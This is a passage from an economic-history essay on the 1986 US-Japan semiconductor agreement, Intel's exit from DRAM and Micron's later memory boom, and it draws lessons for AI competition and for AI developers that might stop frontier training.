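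The dumping complaints put more pressure on Japan because they led to duties on a fixed timetable. Dumping means selling abroad below production cost or below the home-market price. Micron, a small memory maker in Idaho, filed a petition on 64K DRAMs in June 1985. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed theirs on EPROMs on 30 September, according to Irwin, though Lécuyer dates it to October. In December the Commerce Department opened a dumping case on its own initiative for the first time, covering DRAMs of 256K and larger.

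In March 1986 the department's preliminary findings put the fair value of EPROMs at 22 to 188% above the prices Japanese firms charged in the United States. Importers had to post bonds to cover possible duties. Lécuyer says Japanese firms responded to the case by raising their EPROM prices and shipping fewer chips to the United States. But a firm found to be dumping wasn't necessarily losing money. In the 64K case, the one Japanese producer with verifiable figures had made a profit of more than 8%.

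The yen's rise may have helped American chipmakers more than the petitions did. Between 1984 and 1986, it raised the dollar cost of making a chip in Japan by 42%. If processing a wafer cost the same in both countries at the 1984 exchange rate, the yen's rise alone turned the 20% cost advantage Japanese firms had from better yields into a disadvantage of about 14%.

Japan faced duties at the end of July 1986 and reached the Semiconductor Agreement with the United States on the night of the 30th. Each Japanese firm reported its costs, which the Commerce Department used every quarter to set a minimum price for that firm's sales in the United States. A firm with costs of $2.00 a chip could charge $2.00, but a firm with costs of $2.60 couldn't match that price. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries. In a secret letter, it recognised the US industry's expectation that foreign firms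 would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, criticises the price floors for ignoring the learning curve. If a firm's costs fall by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles, then after one doubling, a floor based on its previously reported costs will be 25% above its current cost. The first floors similarly relied on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. The department lowered the floors the next quarter.

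Chips stayed cheaper elsewhere, so traders bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, and at a difference of $2 a chip, one trip could save a buyer more than $40,000. To stop cheap sales in other countries, Japan's trade ministry told firms to cut production. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who had pushed for action against Japan, later called the result "a government-led cartel" and thought Japan had little choice.

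Japanese firms were slow to comply. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, including computers, televisions and power tools. By November the United States had lifted the tariffs on $135 million of those imports, which it had imposed over Japanese sales in other countries. It kept the tariffs on the remaining $165 million, imposed over the lack of progress in opening Japan's market, until the two governments renegotiated the agreement in 1991. The foreign share of Japan's market rose from 8.5% in mid-1986 to 20.2% at the end of 1992.

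### Who gained and who paid

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, though it should have fallen over that period. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers, but also to the production cuts, which had also held back investment in new capacity.

The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. That seems high for a typical machine. A megabyte of memory took 32 of these chips, so a $1.30 rise in the price of each added about $42 per megabyte. Flamm may have used peak prices, or compared prices with the lower level they would otherwise have reached, which would be the better comparison.

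Much of the money went to Japan. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAMs alone in 1988, and Bown notes that some firms spent their gains on developing the next generation. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. By the same estimate, the agreement was responsible for about 2,300 American jobs, or more than $500,000 in higher prices per job.

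The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that doing nothing would have meant losing the American industry to unfair competition. In a defence that Tech Monitor printed, the association said that none of its critics had offered a better idea. But by the time of the agreement, most American firms had already left DRAM, and higher prices didn't bring them back.

The trade agreement with Japan helped Intel mainly in EPROMs. It ended the price war in that market without causing a shortage like the one in DRAM, because American firms had never stopped making EPROMs. Lécuyer thinks the trade measures and the stronger yen preserved money Intel needed to rebuild its factories. The benefits came slowly, since Intel's heaviest losses were in the second half of 1986. Higher memory prices may also have reduced Intel's microprocessor sales somewhat by making computers more expensive.

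The government also helped fund SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chipmakers that started in 1987 with Noyce as its first chief executive. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year for five years. SEMATECH concentrated on improving American chipmaking equipment, which Intel needed to keep its machines running. Bown cites Irwin and Klenow's later finding that members together cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that the consortium reduced duplicated work. Flamm credits SEMATECH with helping to shorten the gap between generations of equipment from three years to two, but he dates the faster innovation from 1994, too late to explain Intel's recovery.

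### The DRAM market without Intel

Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American firms still making DRAMs for sale to others, while IBM and AT&T made them for their own use. Both sellers benefited from the shortage. DRAMs brought in as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

South Korean firms gained too, because the agreement didn't cover them. Samsung had entered the business in 1983 with technology it licensed from Micron, and Hyundai and Goldstar followed. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, although a change in customs categories makes the exact increase uncertain. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping petition against all three firms, and the United States imposed duties.

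American firms tried once to return to making DRAMs. In June 1989 Intel and five others put up $50,000 each towards U.S. Memories, a joint company that would make them. It collapsed in January 1990, after it failed to raise enough money and large buyers such as Apple and Sun Microsystems wouldn't commit to buying its chips. Intel's small contribution suggests it had little interest in returning to the business.

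### Microprocessors or Micron

In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller credits the American chip industry's revival in the 1990s to Micron's entry into memory. Flamm (2024), in a review of the book, calls this implausible because microprocessors and other non-memory chips accounted for most of the growth in American firms' sales during that decade.

The sizes of the two companies support Flamm's argument. Micron's total sales in 1989 were $446 million, while Intel's annual sales grew by $3.9 billion between 1987 and 1992. Micron does show that an American firm could survive in DRAM. In 1989 its profit was 24% of sales, nearly twice Intel's 12.5%. But that year came soon after a severe shortage, and Micron had specialised in memory while Intel was trying to fix its factories.

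Historians and economists also disagree about why American chipmakers recovered. Lécuyer contrasts one account that emphasises better manufacturing and government intervention with another, by Richard Langlois and Edward Steinmueller, that emphasises market changes that favoured Intel and other American firms. The market explanation seems stronger for Intel. A government study that Irwin cites attributed three-quarters of American chipmakers' lost revenue in 1985 to falling demand and a quarter to lost market share, so much of the business was likely to return when computer sales recovered.

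Demand returned in a form that suited Intel especially well. Computer makers wanted 32-bit processors like the 386, and Microsoft's Windows 3.0, released in 1990, was designed to run on 386 machines. Intel kept most of the profit from that demand because it refused to license the chip, and its better factories could make enough chips to meet the demand. Sales rose from $1.9 billion in 1987 to $5.8 billion in 1992, when annual profit passed $1 billion for the first time and Intel was the largest chipmaker in the world.

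## How the case is used in arguments about AI competition, 2010 to 2026

Eighteen years after Intel became the world's largest chipmaker, Grove (2010) warned Americans against giving up businesses much like the memory business he had taken Intel out of. In *How America Can Create Jobs*, he argued that a country that invents things at home and makes them abroad eventually loses its ability to invent. Giving up "commodity" manufacturing today, he wrote, "can lock you out of tomorrow's emerging industry," and his main example was batteries. American firms stopped making consumer electronics, so they had little reason to make the batteries for them. The firms that did make the batteries learned to supply laptops and then electric cars, and Grove doubted that American companies would ever catch up.

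Grove's essay is compatible with Intel's exit from DRAM, although it can look like a change of mind because DRAM was a commodity by 1985. Grove was describing companies that each did what was sensible for themselves and together moved an industry overseas. Intel changed which chips it made but kept making chips in its own American factories, and EPROMs gave it a high-volume product to learn on. A chip company that closed all its fabs would be a closer match for what he feared.

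He also gave a new explanation of how Intel had lost the memory market. He said Intel hesitated to add factories because it wasn't sure of future demand, while its Japanese competitors built them. This probably explains only part of the loss. In 1984 Intel's equipment stood idle most of the time and about half of its chips failed, so it could have made far more chips in the plants it already had.

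Grove proposed a tax on goods made by offshored labour, with the proceeds going to companies that expanded production in the United States. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa agreed with him that jobs and research were important, but in Bloomberg BusinessWeek's *Why Andy Grove Is Wrong About Job Growth* he compared the tax to the Smoot-Hawley tariff of the 1930s. The price floors of 1986 are also a bad precedent for Grove's remedy, because American computer makers paid for them and foreign chipmakers got most of the gains.

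### A firm's interest and a country's

In August 2025 four former Intel directors explicitly distinguished the company's interest from the country's (Barshefsky, Hundt and colleagues, 2025, *Former Intel board members*). Intel had said it would invest in its next manufacturing process, called 14A, only if customers committed to it, and the directors read this as the start of a gradual exit from manufacturing. They thought leaving might be right for Intel because it no longer sold enough of its own chips to justify leading-edge factories.

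The directors thought it would be wrong for the United States if Intel stopped making advanced chips, because American AI companies would then depend on TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC already made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips and nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. The directors thought foreign-owned plants in Arizona wouldn't solve this, because companies develop each new generation of chips close to their research teams at home. They wanted large chip buyers and outside investors to purchase Intel's fabs with government help. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* makes a similar case on military grounds.

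The directors' article doesn't mention DRAM, but a comparison with 1985 supports its argument. When Intel left DRAM, American computer makers could still buy from Texas Instruments, Micron or several Japanese firms, and soon from South Korean ones. If Intel stopped making leading-edge chips, American designers would have only two suppliers, both based in places that a war in East Asia could reach. Intel's exit could therefore harm the country much more now than it did then.

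Intel hasn't left so far. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the company later that August. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry business, which makes chips to order, had revenue of $6.7 billion, up 58% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). However, that figure includes chips made for the rest of Intel, and the directors had complained that the foundry business had too few outside customers.

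### Whether competition beat Japan

Others doubt that the United States needed to protect its chipmakers. In *How America outcompeted Japan*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) writes that Silicon Valley's prospects looked bleak after American producers left DRAM. Yet by 1995 the country was well ahead of Japan, which he attributes to open competition and the freedom to rearrange supply chains.

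Much of his argument concerns who could enter the market. Antitrust pressure led IBM to sell software separately from its machines, which made room for companies like Microsoft. The 1984 breakup of AT&T similarly made room for new companies in telecommunications. Young firms could raise money on the stock market instead of selling themselves to a larger company. They specialised in design and used suppliers in Taiwan and China, which eroded Japan's cost advantage. Japan's linked corporate groups were excellent at refining existing products, but newcomers found it hard to enter the market, which mattered more once software became important.

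Intel's recovery partly fits this account. Compaq, a young company competing with IBM, bought the 386, which weakened IBM's power to make Intel share the design. But Intel then made its money as the chip's only seller. Competition among computer makers helped create a near-monopoly in the processors they all used.

Frey also writes that the United States didn't beat Japan by building tariff walls. It did impose price floors and, in 1987, 100% tariffs, and it helped pay for SEMATECH. These measures helped Intel mostly in EPROMs and came too late to prevent its worst losses, so he is probably right that they didn't decide the outcome. His antitrust comparison is less convincing, because it sets six criminal prosecutions in Japan over 42 years against 2,271 American antitrust cases that seem to include every kind of case, not just criminal ones.

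Frey applies the lesson to AI by asking whether the leading developers will stay independent or end up tied to a few large technology companies. In 2025 he estimated that OpenAI and its close partner Microsoft held roughly two-thirds of the market. He wants closer scrutiny of takeovers and cheaper stock market listings. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund, he explains his reasoning with the example of Soviet planners, who could run standardised production but did badly when technology was uncertain because they had no benchmark for judging a factory's performance.

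Which lesson applies to AI depends largely on how uncertain the next step is. In DRAM, everyone knew the next product would be a chip with four times the capacity, so firms with cheap capital and good factories had the advantage. Rivalry between many small firms helped more when nobody knew which computers or programs would sell. If progress in AI comes mainly from training larger versions of known designs, the memory business is the better comparison and Frey's lesson applies less well, but Frey thinks ideas matter more than scale.

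American chipmakers have argued both for and against trade restrictions. Bown notes that they took a leading role in the trade conflict with Japan but were reluctant participants in the later one with China, when they opposed American restrictions. By then, many of them designed chips and paid Asian firms to make them, and many of their customers were also in Asia. Limits on Japanese imports had hurt a competitor, while limits on exports to China reduced their own sales. Self-interest easily explains the change, so neither position is good evidence of what was best for the country.

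### Leading a sector or spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks arguments about who leads an industry often overlook how technology makes countries powerful. He argues that a country gains power by adopting a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across its whole economy, whereas the usual explanation is that it gains power by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, discusses his 2024 book.

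Japan is Ding's main test case. Japanese firms dominated important electronics industries in the 1980s, and the usual theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread faster and more widely through American businesses. He mainly credits education that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

If Ding is right, who made the memory chips mattered much less than whether American companies could afford computers and find people to program them. In that case, the 1986 price floors may have done some harm by making computers more expensive. Ding thinks the United States is well placed in AI but that its policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China. He calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to the American supply of AI engineers.

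David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers the simpler explanation that Japan failed to catch up because it had too few people. With about half the American population, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match the size of the American economy. China has about four times the American population and needs only a quarter of the output per person, so Kang thinks Japan's failure should give the United States little reassurance about China.

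Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These two figures can't come from the same measure of output. With half of America's population and 85% of its output per person, Japan would have had an economy about 43% as large. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates, at which the strong yen made Japan's economy look larger. The reply therefore doesn't weaken Kang's objection much, although that objection concerns the size of economies and doesn't explain why American productivity grew faster.

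Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, complains that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also points out that the benefits can take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians will wait.

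Businesses can adopt a technology widely only if they can get the parts for it, and in 2026 memory was one of the parts in short supply.

### The business Intel left

AI data centres need huge amounts of DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips so that data reaches an AI processor faster. Micron, the small Idaho firm that filed a dumping petition in 1985, is now the world's third-largest memory maker. Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) reports revenue of $37.4 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. In the 2026 fiscal year, its revenue rose to $133.2 billion and its net profit was $85.0 billion, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*.

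Prices explain much of the increase. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that they raised Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to 87%. The latest quarters of the two companies compare as follows:

| | Micron, June–August 2026 | Intel, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $54.2 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Net profit | $37.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
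| Gross margin | 87% | 43% |

Micron's revenue in those three months exceeded Intel's for all of 2025, which was $52.9 billion. Intel also lost $11.44 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). Its ordinary business probably did better than that total. For the second quarter, Intel (2026) reported a loss of $2.16 a share but an adjusted profit of $0.42, so most of that quarter's loss came from items excluded from the adjusted figure.

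Intel could easily have failed in DRAM if it had stayed. Micron is the American firm that survived, but a fair comparison has to include the other DRAM makers. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. NEC and Hitachi, two of the firms that had beaten Intel, combined their DRAM businesses into Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012 and which Micron then bought.

The profits also came very late. A company that wants a 10% annual return should value $85 billion in 2026 at about $1.7 billion in 1985, because money invested at that rate grows roughly fiftyfold in 41 years. If Intel had a one in twenty chance of doing as well as Micron, the expected value falls to $85 million, less than the $100 million cost of the plant Intel's engineers had suggested.

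This estimate is rough because the odds are invented. Micron expects supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028, and a few more years like 2026 would raise the value well above the cost of one plant. But Intel would have had to pay for new plants through forty years of booms and slumps, with money it could have spent on microprocessors. Also, nobody in 1985 could have known that AI would cause a memory shortage.

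Even much later, Intel itself did not foresee the shortage. It went on to make flash memory, which keeps data without power, and in 2020 agreed to sell that business to the South Korean firm SK Hynix. It has since returned to DRAM on a small scale, working with Saimemory, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, to develop stacked memory for AI computers. The memory would use less power.

### How success narrowed Intel

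The better criticism of Intel's choice is Burgelman's 2002 argument that success in microprocessors had locked the company into the personal computer market. Middle managers had been able to shift Intel's direction in the early 1980s, but Grove, as chief executive from 1987 to 1998, set strategy from the top and focused it on the PC. This worked extremely well for years, but new businesses that didn't serve the PC struggled to get support.

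Fortune (2024) similarly attributes Intel's later failures to its preoccupation with chips for PCs and data centres, which made it miss first smartphones and then AI chips. Intel's old rule for allocating wafers helps explain how this can happen. Applied to a cheap phone chip twenty years later, the rule would again have favoured PC processors, although this time the rejected product had better prospects.

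Lock-in is only one possible explanation. Barshefsky and her co-authors blame missed deadlines and poor execution, which can happen under any strategy. Intel also still had microprocessors to sell to AI companies. Its data centre and AI revenue rose 78% in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.3 billion, and demand for its server processors exceeded supply.

### Applying the case to AI

An AI developer that has fallen behind may consider whether to stop training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Intel's exit is a reasonable precedent if the developer has another good business, such as cloud computing or software that can run on someone else's model. Intel had little DRAM revenue left to lose, and its 386 processor was nearly ready. The precedent is much less useful for a developer that sells little except access to its own models, because it would be giving up most of its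 income.

The developer might also gradually leave the race without deciding to. It has a limited number of AI chips to divide between training its next model and serving customers with the current one. Training earns nothing until the new model is finished, so a rule that assigned chips by current profit would give training too few. Intel's rule had a similar flaw but probably did the company little harm. The same rule could seriously harm an AI developer if the developer learns things from each model that it needs for the next and can't get elsewhere.

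For a country considering giving up one layer of the AI supply chain, the number of remaining suppliers matters more than whether the business is currently profitable. How long it would take to re-enter the business also matters. U.S. Memories failed in 1990 although DRAM had just been very profitable, which suggests that a country shouldn't count on returning once prices rise.

Keeping a domestic producer doesn't make memory cheap during a shortage. The United States still has Micron, and American AI companies still pay its high prices. At a gross margin of 87%, a chip that costs $13 to make sells for $100. Having Micron at home does keep some of the profit in the country, and it would be valuable if a war cut off Asian supplies. The security argument for keeping a domestic producer is therefore stronger than the argument about prices.

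Intel's exit is weak evidence about what would happen if an AI developer stopped for safety reasons. Intel left because it was losing, not to slow anyone else down. It had at most 5% of the market, and its competitors kept making DRAM. Memory chips kept improving after it left, as expected given its small share.

In the earlier learning-curve example, a rival that has made 15% of all chips has 40.5 units of experience, of which 0.9 come from Intel's 3% share. If Intel's chips had not been made and no other firm had replaced them, the rival's costs would be about 0.7% higher. If the departing firm had made 30% of the chips, the rival's costs would be about 8% higher. AI developers may learn from one another in quite different ways, but the example suggests that a leader's withdrawal could matter much more than Intel's did and still might not slow the others much.

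A leading AI company could also affect its rivals in ways that Intel couldn't. It might persuade governments that the danger was real, or offer to stop only if others did. But if it stopped, its researchers might join a competitor, whereas Intel's memory developers mostly moved to microprocessors within the company. Grove's question about what a new chief executive would do is little help in deciding whether to stop, because it concerns what would be good for the company, and a dangerous model could harm many people outside it.
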